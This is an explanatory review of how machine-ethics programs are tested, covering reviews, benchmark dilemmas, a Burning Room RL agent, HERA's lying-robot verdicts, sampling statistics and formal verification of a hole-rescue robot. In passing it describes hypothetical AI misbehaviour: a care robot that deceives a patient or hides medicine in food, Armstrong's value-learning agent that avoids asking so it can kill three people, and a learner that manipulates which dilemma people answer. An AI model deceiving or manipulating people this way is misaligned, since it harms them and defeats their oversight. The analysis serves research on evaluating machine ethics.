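To test whether a program follows its ethical standard, a tester has to know what the standard is and who chose it, but most of the papers do not specify who decided what was right. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", in which developers build their methods around their own moral sensitivities. They conclude that the systematic evaluation and benchmarking of these programs is still an open problem.

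A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error, so it needs an environment to act in, and its designers nearly always have somewhere to run an experiment. The reviewers class 28 of the papers as at least partly empirical, whereas many systems in the older literature had never run at all. However, the reinforcement learning experiments mostly use artificial settings, and their results are hard to compare.

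### What counts as an evaluation

In a 2025 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Zhong and colleagues cover machine ethics more broadly, though mainly single-agent systems. They describe each system by the source of its ethical guidance, how it reaches decisions, and how it is evaluated. Within evaluation, they distinguish the criterion, which is what researchers want to know, from the technique researchers use to find out.

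One criterion is *normative ethical performance*, which means doing what a stated principle requires. For instance, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield examined a robot meant to keep a human from falling into a hole. They checked that the robot chooses an action it predicts will end with the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other available action.

*Descriptive ethical performance* means agreeing with human judgements. Andrea Loreggia and colleagues used this criterion in 2022 when they compared their system's decisions with answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The two criteria can conflict, for example when most people would wake a sleeping patient to give them a vitamin pill but the robot's principle forbids it.

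The remaining criterion, *computational efficiency*, covers running time and computing errors. Jakob Stenseke and Christian Balkenius, for example, measured the speed of three ethical algorithms in ten simulated situations. Speed matters because a robot that takes too long to decide whether to catch a falling patient is useless, however good its principles are. Efficiency is also relatively easy to compare between systems, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how they compare ethically.

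The techniques are *empirical methods*, in which researchers run the system and examine the results, and *formal methods*, or proofs. Researchers can use either to assess more than one criterion. Felix Lindner and colleagues, for instance, used proofs to show how hard it is to compute plans under different ethical principles, which is a question about efficiency.

A large experiment may still reveal little about ethics. In 2018 Loreggia and colleagues tested a method for deciding when a machine may follow its own preferences. They represented the preferences and the ethical principles as two diagrams, calculated the distance between them, and counted a decision as ethical if the distance was below a threshold. They generated 1,000 pairs of diagrams and measured the computing time, the error rate, and how much of its preferences the machine had to sacrifice, but they did not specify what the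 ethical principles were. The experiment is much bigger than a demonstration on two dilemmas, but it shows only whether the distance can be calculated quickly and accurately, not whether a machine using the method would behave well.

Zhong and colleagues report that nearly half of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation, while most bottom-up papers had one. They do not count merely walking the reader through an example as evaluation, so their "no evaluation" roughly corresponds to the categories "informal" and "none" in the review by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Those two categories contain 15 of that review's 30 top-down entries, almost the same share. The reviews also agree on bottom-up work, since four of the seven bottom-up entries in Tolmeijer and colleagues' review had a test or proof, although seven entries are very few.

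According to Zhong and colleagues, the main reason may be that many authors never implemented their ideas fully enough to run them. This would explain the difference between the designs. Philosophers and logicians can publish principles without a working program, but someone who trains a network on labelled cases can hold some of them back to test it.

They are less clear about how researchers evaluate top-down systems. In one passage they write that researchers tend to use formal methods for systems based on principles, and in another that evaluations of top-down systems are typically empirical. The table by Tolmeijer and colleagues has eight tests and seven proofs among its top-down entries, so neither technique clearly dominated.

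The choice of standard also tends to follow from the design. Researchers who build a care robot on a principle usually check it against that principle, and those who train one on nurses' decisions usually check it against what people say. If the first robot never broke its rule and the second matched the nurses in 95% of cases, nobody could tell from these results which one to put on a ward. Zhong and colleagues list *ETHICS*, a dataset for testing learning programs, under both criteria because it contains scenarios written to represent different ethical theories and people's judgements of those scenarios.

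### What remained unsolved

Bruce McLaren, who built SIROCCO, listed several challenges for the field in 2006, and Zhong and colleagues consider many of them still open:

- It is hard to connect abstract ethical rules with particular situations.
- People do not agree on the best ethical theory.
- Programmers find it hard to make ethics computable without simplifying assumptions or subjective interpretation.
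- Nobody fully understands how humans make ethical decisions, which seem to depend on culture and belief, among other things.

Zhong and colleagues add some challenges to these. They think researchers often blur ethical principles, social norms and legal rules. "Do no harm" and "shake hands when meeting someone" are different kinds of instruction, and a machine that must break one of them should presumably not treat them alike. Tests can also blur these categories, as the mixed category of "laws" in the review by Tolmeijer and colleagues showed, so a score for ethical behaviour can mean quite different things.

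Bottom-up systems also depend mostly on English texts and on the judgements of people from English-speaking backgrounds. A program that agrees with these people may do worse for people from other backgrounds, and a test using the same kind of data would not show this. Zhong and colleagues also ask whether machines should copy human conduct, since most sources of guidance describe what humans do or ought to do.

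They recommend more work on particular domains, using principles and datasets that ethicists and domain experts help to write. By contrast, Yu and colleagues reported in 2018 that AI researchers largely agreed that general frameworks were better than ad hoc rules. A general framework is more useful if it works, but testers have to show that it works in many settings. For testing, the figures of Tolmeijer and colleagues favour the narrower approach, because systems tied to a domain were much more likely to have a test.

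Zhong and colleagues found no standard measure or generally accepted method for evaluation. They welcome the growing number of shared datasets and test environments, but add that many are not yet popular and that far fewer exist for systems that do not learn from data.

### How independent are the reviews?

| Review | Sample | Method | Finding on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2018 | 20 works | Selection from leading conferences and journals | None stated |
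| Winfield and colleagues, 2019 | 5 demonstrations | No stated search | Laboratory proofs of concept only |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2020 | 49 papers | Systematic search | About half had no test or proof |
| Nallur, 2020 | 10 systems | Author's selection | Four had neither a user study nor a simulation |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, 2024 | 48 or 62 papers | Systematic search | Few shared settings; baselines without ethics |
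| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Broad, mainly single-agent systems | Representative overview | Nearly half of top-down papers had no evaluation |

The six reviews point in the same direction, but some of them cover the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent reviews would provide. At least four of the 20 works in the survey by Yu and colleagues are also in the table by Tolmeijer and colleagues: GenEth, Cointe's judging agents, Berreby's logic program, and Noothigattu's system for self-driving cars. Three of the five projects listed by Winfield and colleagues are also in that table. Vishwanath and colleagues call the overlap among the reviews by Yu, Tolmeijer and Nallur significant.

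The survey of 2025 also includes many of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues had classified, such as Utilibot, SIROCCO, HERA, Reed's model of military decisions and Dennis's aircraft planner. This overlap partly explains why both reviews find that about half of top-down systems lack an evaluation. Tolmeijer and Nallur often disagreed about whether a given system had an evaluation, so it is still reassuring that two other readings of the literature lead to similar totals.

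The review of reinforcement learning is more independent, because most of its papers appeared after 2018, the last year in the sample of Tolmeijer and colleagues. But it is new evidence for a somewhat different conclusion, that researchers rarely test their systems in shared settings or against one another. It doesn't show what share of systems had no test at all, and the count by Tolmeijer and colleagues remains the best evidence for that.

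The method used by Vishwanath and colleagues is not fully independent either. They largely searched the same databases as Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose review they call the only systematic one before theirs. They also used similar search terms, but added "value alignment".

But Vishwanath and colleagues did not search the publications of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Tolmeijer and colleagues had searched. This may be why their review of reinforcement learning in machine ethics does not cite the learning program by Abel and colleagues, which appeared at one of the association's workshops and which both 2020 reviews cover. The program is one of the best-known early examples, so the review has probably missed others. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that no review of so scattered a field is likely to be exhaustive, and Zhong and colleagues did not aim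 for an exhaustive review.

Many of the reviewers also build such systems. Winfield's own robots are among his five demonstrations, Dennis and Slavkovik helped design the aircraft planner, and Nallur later co-wrote a paper on a robot for elderly care. They therefore have a reason to present existing work favourably, but also a reason to stress how much remains to be done, since they may want to do it. At least one group criticised its own work. Zhong and colleagues list a 2020 paper that three of the four of them helped write among those that offer only a guided example instead of a formal evaluation.

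## Why are systems tried on so few invented scenarios, and what does success show?

Papers that offer only a worked example often reuse one from earlier papers. Nallur lists four dilemmas as common test material: the trolley problem, the Burning Room, Cake or Death, and the lying dilemma. Researchers who train programs by reinforcement learning tend to use small games instead, though different teams seldom use the same one. These dilemmas and games are easy to create and describe, but a program can handle all of them perfectly and still follow a bad principle.

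### The usual dilemmas and games

In the *trolley problem*, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Nallur calls it the most popular dilemma for evaluating ethical machines. Small changes to the story affect people's answers. According to Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys*, most philosophers think diverting the trolley is permissible, but most lay people think pushing a heavy person off a bridge to stop it is wrong, although both acts kill one person and save five.

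Researchers still use the trolley problem. *MoralityGym* (2026) presents 98 scenarios, most of them inspired by it, in which a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. Trolleys run along tracks on the grid, and the robot can pull levers to redirect the trolleys. Humans, animals and other robots stand on or near the tracks. Researchers can change the number and positions of these characters.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) introduced *Cake or Death*, a scenario based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns equal probability to the claims that baking people cakes is right and that killing them is right. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Armstrong used the scenario to expose a fault in a formula for machines that learn their values, and did not build the agent.

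The *lying dilemma* comes from *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017). A care robot has to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat healthy food, but he is very unmotivated. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails, which makes him do his daily exercises.

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) includes a scenario called *Burning Room*, in which a robot's owner sends it to fetch something from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. The risk would be worth taking for a beloved pet but not for a can of soda.

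*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that *vegan Pac-Man*, in which the player should not eat the ghosts, contains only prohibitions, so it cannot test whether a program would go out of its way to do something good. The *public civility game* does include a duty to do good, since the player should take the rubbish in its path to the bin, but its grid is very small. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) calls moral grid worlds in general overly simplistic and suited only to narrow ethical questions.

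### What the program in the Burning Room received

The program did not have to recognise a fire or understand a request. Abel and colleagues described every state of the world with five yes-or-no values: whether the room is on fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, whether the owner values the robot more than the object, and whether the object has safely reached the owner. The robot could take a short route, take a long route that avoids any fire, or ask the owner which matters more. If there was a fire, the short route destroyed the robot with a probability of 0.7, and the long route took so long that the object burned with a probability of 0.05. The authors also set the rewards by hand:

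| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot delivers the object by the short route | 10 |
| The robot delivers the object by the long route | 6 |
| The object is destroyed | −10 |
| The robot is destroyed, and the owner valued the object more | −5 |
| The robot is destroyed, and the owner valued the robot more | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

Success meant that the plan with the highest expected reward looked sensible. Abel and colleagues report that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first, and otherwise it should take the short route.

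Their own figures support asking first only if the robot already considers one answer more likely. They calculate that in a fire the long route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking subtracts 0.5 and leads to a route worth either 5.7 or 6.5, depending on the answer. If the robot considers both answers equally likely, asking first is worth at most 5.6, so the robot should just take the long route.

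The figures are also doubtful. The 5.7 leaves out the penalty for losing the object. Including it lowers the value of the long route to 5.2, which puts asking slightly ahead at 5.35. But the 6.5 seems to include the reward for delivering the object even when the fire destroys the robot on the way. Without that reward, the short route through a fire is worth −0.5 at best, so the robot should never take it and has no reason to ask. The program may have used better values than those printed in the paper. Still, asking first sounds so reasonable that readers can easily overlook a mistake in the arithmetic behind it.

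The arithmetic is simpler in Cake or Death, the other dilemma that Abel and colleagues tried. Baking a cake without asking has an expected value of 0.5, killing without asking has 1.5, and asking first has 2. The program therefore asks and acts on the answer, killing three people if it is told that killing is right. This still counts as success, because the dilemma was meant to test whether the program would seek information before acting.

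Abel and colleagues also argue that, because their program avoids ways of learning that carry a high penalty, it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. Neither dilemma tests this, because the program can learn only by asking a question, which loses it half a point in one dilemma and nothing in the other.

### What the lying robot received

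Lindner and colleagues wrote the story of Mr. Smith as a chain of yes-or-no statements: if the robot lies, Mr. Smith has a false belief; if he has the false belief, he is motivated; if he is motivated, he exercises; and if he exercises, he is healthy. They assigned values of −1 to the false belief, 5 to good health and −5 to poor health, and specified that the robot intends to make him healthy. The robot did not have to notice that Mr. Smith was unmotivated or work out that the lie would succeed.

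Their software, HERA, then checked the lie against three principles. The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total value. Lying scores 4 and the alternative has a negative total, so the robot must lie. The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. It forbids the lie, because the robot uses the false belief to make Mr. Smith healthy. The Pareto principle rules out an action only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. It permits both options, since lying is better for his health and not lying is better for the truth of his beliefs.

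Lindner and colleagues did not mark any of these verdicts as correct. They describe their evaluation as a demonstration by example, and the software succeeded if its verdicts followed from the definitions of the principles. This is a reasonable aim for a program designed to represent several moral views. But Lindner and colleagues did not discover that the three principles disagree, because they had picked them for giving different verdicts on the paper's dilemmas.

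### Why this material is so common

A new scenario takes work if someone has to write the input by hand. Lindner and colleagues also modelled a boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. They could not reuse their model of the trolley problem, because the biggest person dies whatever the crew does and the equations have to reflect this. Testing HERA on a hundred situations would require a hundred models, each with its own values and intentions, and Lindner and colleagues accept this as a limitation. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed also needed hand-prepared input.

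Trials with people cost even more. Nallur writes that reassurance about a robot's moral principles requires careful and expensive experiments. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage with volunteers, and in some experiments a second robot has played the human.

Even when researchers recruit people, they may not be testing the machine's ethics. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had participants talk with Immanuel, the robot that runs HERA, about whether a particular lie was permissible. The robot signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant, and finally asked for a justification. The study measured how well people accepted the robot, not whether its verdicts were right. Nallur credits HERA with a user study, which may be this one.

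Limits on computation also keep the settings small. Five yes-or-no values give 32 possible states. If a care robot looks after 20 patients, and each either wants a reminder or does not, there are more than a million combinations. The program in the Burning Room also cannot observe what its owner prefers, so it needs a plan for every sequence of observations it might make. With three possible observations at each step, ten steps produce 59,049 sequences. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan for such problems is intractable even with a limited number of steps, and they leave approximate methods to future work. A neural network can handle far more states by estimating their values, but Vishwanath and colleagues note that such programs often fail to converge on the best policy.

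Finally, there is no agreed alternative to dilemmas. Engineers and computer scientists are used to benchmarks, and Nallur writes that dilemmas give them a "neutral" and "objective" way of testing a machine. A famous dilemma comes from outside the project and has defenders on both sides, so choosing it does not seem to favour any theory. Nallur expects researchers to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes another objective method. He thinks they could add more dilemmas to answer the complaint that the current ones cover too few domains, but he finds it harder to answer critics who consider dilemmas unsuitable altogether. Brookings makes the second kind of complaint about self-driving cars, arguing that the trolley problem distracts from how the cars work and how much influence people have over the cars' decisions.

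A dilemma is no longer neutral once someone has expressed it in numbers. Lindner and colleagues gave Mr. Smith's health five times the weight of his false belief. If they had assigned −12 to the false belief instead of −1, the utilitarian principle would have forbidden the lie.

### Examples that build theory

Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that informal examples may be enough when a paper is mainly building a theory. Armstrong's paper shows how useful an example can be in theoretical work, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim.

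Armstrong started with an agent that judges each possible outcome by all the values that might be right, weighted by how likely each is to be right. In the faulty version of the formula, the agent applies its current uncertainty even to a future in which it will have received an answer. Without asking, it would kill three people, which it values at 1.5 (half of three), rather than bake one cake, which it values at 0.5 (half of one). If it asks, there is an even chance that it will be told cake is right and bake one, which it still values at only 0.5, and an even chance that it will be told killing is right and kill three people, which it values at 1.5. The average is 1, so the agent kills three people without asking. Armstrong says the mistake is obvious in this toy case but easy to make without realising it.

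Correcting the formula did not remove the problem. If the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore considered a further condition, that no action should change how likely the agent expects each value to be after it has acted. But he found a variant of the example that meets this condition and still goes wrong. In it, the agent does not yet know whether it will be able to make three cakes or only one, or which of cake and killing will be the easy option. If it expects to hear that the right option is the hard one, it again prefers not to know, because it would have to settle for one of something instead of three. So Armstrong required the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

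The example's simplicity helps here because readers can check every number themselves. Armstrong did not need a representative sample of situations to show that a formula can fail. He also did not rely on examples alone, and Tolmeijer and colleagues classify his paper as including a logical proof.

A successful example supports a much weaker claim. Abel and colleagues' program asked before acting, which showed that their method avoids Armstrong's problem in at least one case. They also give a general argument, which supports the method more than the example does. Their program treats the right values as a fixed fact about the world that it has yet to discover, so it cannot make its task easier by avoiding information.

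Lindner and colleagues also used Cake or Death, but their robot cannot ask questions. Instead, it updates its beliefs by watching people praise or condemn cakes and deaths. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, it raises the probability that baking is permissible under the utilitarian principle from 0.5 to 0.8. The same dilemma appears in three papers, but their results cannot be compared because each paper uses it to study a different question.

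### Different principles can pass the same test

A short test may be unable to tell one principle from another. HERA's verdicts on acting in the three dilemmas are a good example:

| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

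If a tester used only the trolley and boat dilemmas, and asked only whether the robot may act, all three principles would produce the same answers. Adding the lie would distinguish double effect from the other two. To tell those two apart, the tester would also have to ask whether the robot may do nothing. The utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing in all three dilemmas, but the Pareto principle forbids it only in the boat dilemma.

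The same difficulty arises between two versions of one principle. Suppose a care robot calculates two scores for how much better acting would be than refraining, one for the patient's benefit and one for her autonomy. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and acts if the total is positive. One team weights benefit and autonomy at 1 each, while another weights benefit at 3 and autonomy at 2.

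| Possible action | Benefit | Autonomy | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a forgetful patient who finds reminders slightly annoying | 2 | −1 | 1, act | 4, act |
| Press a reluctant patient to take a vitamin pill | 1 | −2 | −1, refrain | −1, refrain |
| Remind a patient who has asked for reminders | 1 | 1 | 2, act | 5, act |
| Hide heart medicine in the food of a patient who has refused it | 3 | −4 | −1, refrain | 1, act |

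The two robots make the same choices about the reminders and the vitamin pill. If the test had only those three cases, both would pass, and nobody would learn that one of them would medicate patients in secret.

Infinitely many other weights would also pass, because benefit only has to count for more than half as much as autonomy and less than twice as much. The patient who has asked for reminders does not narrow this range, since any two positive weights give the right answer for her. If the testers decide that the robot should not hide the medicine, benefit must count for less than four thirds as much as autonomy, but this still leaves a wide range.

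To tell rival designs apart, testers need cases near the point where the verdict changes. These cases may also be the hardest for people to judge, and so have the least certain answers. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave different verdicts in exactly the cases that participants rated as morally difficult.

The choice of cases can also unintentionally favour a principle. Armstrong observes that a machine that learns its values from simple examples could manipulate the outcome by choosing which version of the trolley problem to ask about. People's answers about diverting the trolley would suggest minimising deaths, while their answers about pushing someone off a bridge would suggest that some ways of saving lives are forbidden. Designers who pick a few familiar dilemmas can bias their results in the same way.

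### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose every case has an agreed right answer, and testers draw *n* cases at random from those a robot will meet in use. If the robot would pass a proportion *p* of all such cases, its chance of passing all *n* is *p* to the power *n*. When it does pass them all, the testers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this less than 5% likely. The lowest remaining value, 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, is called the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true pass rate.

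| Cases passed, with no failures | Lower bound on the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Nallur's list has four dilemmas, and Shim and Arkin tried their robot mediator in four scenarios. Even if the four cases had been a random sample, a robot that fails more than half the time could have passed them all. A 95% pass rate may not be good enough either, because a robot that handles 40 refusals a day on a busy ward would still make an average of two mistakes a day.

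The calculation depends on random sampling. To test the care robot this way, researchers could record every refusal on several wards for a month and draw 59 of them at random. The formula does not apply to cases picked by hand, however many there are. Ninety-eight random cases without a failure would give a lower bound of 97%, but a perfect score on the 98 scenarios of *MoralityGym* would not support that figure for a care robot. Those scenarios are mostly variations on the trolley problem, not refusals on a ward, so the score would mainly be evidence of how a system handles trolley problems.

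Hand-picked cases are useful because a random sample can easily miss rare emergencies. If one refusal in a hundred is life-threatening, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 59 contains none. Testers who care about such refusals should include some deliberately. Failing any of them shows that the robot has a serious fault, however rare the situation is, but passing them all does not show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

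### When the authors judge their own scenarios

A good result is even harder to interpret when the designers judge the system's output themselves, because the same gap in their thinking can affect the principle, the scenarios and the verdicts. If they never considered that a patient who says "later" may mean "no", they won't program a care robot to notice this or write a scenario about it.

The designers can also keep adjusting the program until it passes, which is a normal way to develop software. If the robot presses a patient too hard to take her vitamins, they reduce the weight on benefit and run the example again. But the example is then no longer a test, because they would not have published the program until it gave the answer they wanted. To find out whether the new weights work elsewhere, they need cases they did not use to set them.

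A strange result is also easier to explain away when there is no answer key. The principle of double effect forbids using a harm as a means to a good end, yet HERA classified throwing the man off the boat as permissible under it. Lindner and colleagues admit that this seems to contradict the principle. They explain that the man would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not cause his death by their definition of a cause. By the same definition, someone who stabbed him on the sinking boat would not have caused his death either. An outside panel might well have counted the verdict as an error, at least in the definition.

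Lindner and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the principle of double effect permits the robot not to lie. In one passage they write that it does, but in their table of verdicts they mark the principle as not applicable. They would probably have noticed the inconsistency if they had needed to score the answer as right or wrong.

Still, author inspection can show that a principle can be expressed in a form a program can apply, which is more than showing that the code runs. For double effect this is a real achievement, since the principle depends on what an agent intends and what causes what, and the authors had to define both precisely. An odd verdict can also be useful because it can reveal an unexpected consequence of a definition.

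Lindner and colleagues put HERA on a website, and Abel and colleagues offered their code to anyone who contacted them. Other researchers could therefore write their own scenarios and decide on the right answers before running either program, although they would still have to turn each scenario into numbers by hand.

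## What happened when systems were tested more thoroughly?

Some designers went beyond worked examples by comparing their program's answers with those of experts or lay people, running it on a robot that could visibly fail, or proving properties of its code. Several of these checks exposed faults that a single example could easily have missed. But nearly all used small or artificial settings, and people usually prepared the program's input by hand.

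### Comparing programs with ethicists

In the 1990s, Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren built Truth-Teller to compare pairs of cases in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth. The program lists the reasons for and against telling the truth and describes the ethically relevant similarities and differences between the cases. It does not decide what the person should do. Ashley and McLaren asked professional ethicists to grade its comparisons. This is a better check than author inspection because the ethicists had not built the program. But a grade may depend partly on how well the text reads, and an ethicist can miss an omission if she has not thought of the missing point herself.

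McLaren's later program SIROCCO takes a case in engineering ethics and suggests which earlier cases and parts of the professional code are relevant. The engineers' review board had cited precedents and code provisions in its decisions, so McLaren could score the program's suggestions against those citations. He also compared SIROCCO with ordinary text-search software, and SIROCCO did better. That comparison is more informative than one with a program designed for a different job.

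The test did not cover verdicts on whether the engineer acted rightly, since SIROCCO does not produce them. Someone also has to rewrite each case in a restricted language before the program can use it. The board's citations are an imperfect standard for scoring, because SIROCCO's score drops when it suggests a relevant provision that the board happened not to mention.

The Andersons' programs recommend actions. MedEthEx, from 2006, learned general rules from training cases in medical ethics, with the aim of finding rules that trained biomedical ethicists would accept. For example, if a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save his life, it advises the nurse to try again to change his mind, because he may not foresee the consequences of refusing and so his decision is less than fully autonomous. Nallur notes that the Andersons never tried MedEthEx with users in a real setting.

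GenEth, its successor, learns a principle for choosing between two actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that each action gets a score on every relevant ethical feature, and the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. Suppose reminding a patient scores 2 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, while leaving her alone scores −1 and 1. The differences are then 3 and −2. The learned principle divides all possible combinations of differences into regions, and the region a pair of actions falls in determines which action is preferred.

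The Andersons connected GenEth to a simulator for the Nao robot, which had to choose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine, and notifying an overseer. The principle used eight features and had 13 regions. A tester would need at least 13 comparisons to test each region once, and more to check whether the borders are in the right places. Even if one action could only be better than, equal to or worse than another on each feature, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

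The Andersons used their Ethical Turing Test to evaluate what GenEth had learned. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match an ethicist's. How many matches are impressive depends partly on how many options each dilemma has. With two options, a program that guessed at random would match the ethicist about half the time.

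People disagree about whether ethicists should be the judges at all. A more practical limit is that the test does not cover how actions are scored on each feature. People wrote GenEth's training scenarios by hand, and the program, like W.D., compares actions only after they have been scored.

### Comparing programs with lay people

In 2008 Morteza Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM, their program that applies moral rules and compares cases, on dilemmas from published psychology experiments. They checked whether it made the same choices as the participants. Both the dilemmas and the expected answers came from those experiments, so the researchers had less opportunity to favour their own program.

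However, psychologists often design dilemmas to isolate one factor, such as whether a harm results from an action or an omission, so these dilemmas may be no closer to ordinary life than the trolley problem. Scoring a program against the majority choice also hides how divided people were. If 55% of participants would divert a trolley and 45% would not, a program that diverts it still gets full marks.

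Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural network learned from short descriptions of killing or letting someone die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It then classified descriptions it had not been trained on. Testing on new cases guards against a network that has only memorised its training examples. But every description was built from a few standard parts, such as who acted, what they did, and their motive or the result. The test therefore showed whether the network could handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not how it would respond to a consideration missing from all the descriptions, such as a promise made to the victim.

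### A robot that tries to keep people out of a hole

A robot that must act in time can fail even if its principle is good. In 2014 Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates each available action before the robot chooses one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield describe the experiments in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) and then try to verify a version of the design mathematically.

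The robot, a small and fairly simple wheeled machine called an e-puck, had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks, programmed to move towards the hole, played the humans. They also tended to avoid collisions, so the robot could divert one by moving into its path.

In the basic design, each simulated outcome gets a score for each person or robot involved: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human, even if that risks a collision. The program that ran on the e-puck instead used a weighted sum of how close each action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would put the robot or a human in danger, and how close it would bring the robot to the humans.

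When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot saved it every time. When two did, the robot saved neither in about 42% of runs, both in 9%, and one in the rest. It saved an average of about 0.67 stand-ins per run, fewer than when there was only one to save.

A robot that ignored one of the two stand-ins might have done better. If it had saved the other as reliably as when there was only one, the average would have been 1. Dennis and colleagues write that the outcome depended on noise and the starting conditions, because these affected which stand-in moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. A robot that keeps reassessing the situation may also lose time by turning from one stand-in to the other.

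The robot tested by Winfield and colleagues had a perfect record in trials with one stand-in for a person. Only when they added a second did it sometimes save neither. Recognizing this as a weakness didn't require a panel of ethicists, since nobody disputes that saving one is better than saving neither. The experiment was still far from a real rescue. The stand-ins were predictable machines, a motion-capture system tracked the robot's position, and a real person might not step aside for an approaching robot.

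### What a model of the robot could prove

Dennis and colleagues then wrote a version of the consequence engine that a model checker could examine. The number of possible situations had to be finite, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

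They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the humans sometimes did. In some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not go straight to the human without falling in itself. They could prove only that a human did not fall if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

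Dennis and colleagues had not expected even this weaker claim to hold for both humans, because if both stepped towards the hole at once and the robot could reach either, it would have to abandon one. This situation never arose in the model. The robot could not detect that the humans were in danger until they had moved, and its first move was always to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. So whenever both humans were in danger, the hole was between the robot and the second human. The claim held partly because of how the robot happened to break ties. If it had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result would have been different.

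A program that calculates probabilities showed how the humans fared. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The results differ greatly from those with real robots:

| With two humans in danger | Robot trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one saved | About 58% | 100% |
| Both saved | 9% | 28% |
| Neither saved | About 42% | 0% |
| Average number saved | 0.67 | 1.28 |

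Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the coarse grid, where the robot could cross the whole arena in one step. The e-pucks that stood in for humans also moved steadily towards the hole, while the humans on the grid moved at random. The checker's proofs were correct for the grid, but anyone who used them to predict the physical robot's behaviour would have wrongly expected it always to save at least one human.

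The robot's first move also shows the limits of looking only one action ahead. Moving to the corner was safe for everyone at the time but could leave the robot unable to help a moment later. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine cannot recognise when an action will leave only unethical options.

They also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides with something, or the robot does. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that the engine let a human fall only if every other action also led to a human falling, and let the robot fall only if every other action led to a human falling, the robot falling, or a human colliding with something.

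No realistic number of physical trials could cover all these combinations. But the proof only confirms the designers' order of priorities, in which any harm to a human outweighs any harm to the robot, so the robot would have to destroy itself to spare someone a light bump. Dennis and colleagues concede that it may sometimes be acceptable for a robot to move too close to a person to save itself from destruction, and that their language for programming the engine cannot express this.

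The proof also did not cover some situations. The engine can add up the outcomes for several people, so with the 2014 scores, three collisions would count as 12 and one fall as 10. An engine using these scores would let one person fall into the hole rather than bump into three. The abstract check could not have found this because it allowed at most one human collision and one human fall per action.

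### From e-pucks to humanoids

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield's Asimov-style Nao robot, described in a 2018 article, also had a consequence engine. According to Nallur, the engine ran every few seconds, and the robot returned to its old goals after achieving any new ones the engine set. The engine gave the largest penalty to predicted violations of the first law, which protects humans, and the smallest to violations of the third, which protects the robot.

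Switching from the e-puck robot to the Nao introduced a new way to fail. Dennis and Fisher explain that the e-puck divided its surroundings into discrete positions and evaluated every possible action, while the Nao evaluated only a sample of them. If the action that would save someone is not in the sample, the robot cannot choose it, however well its penalties are set. In 2018, researchers at the same laboratory were working on an engine that would request more options if it rated the existing ones as not ethical enough.

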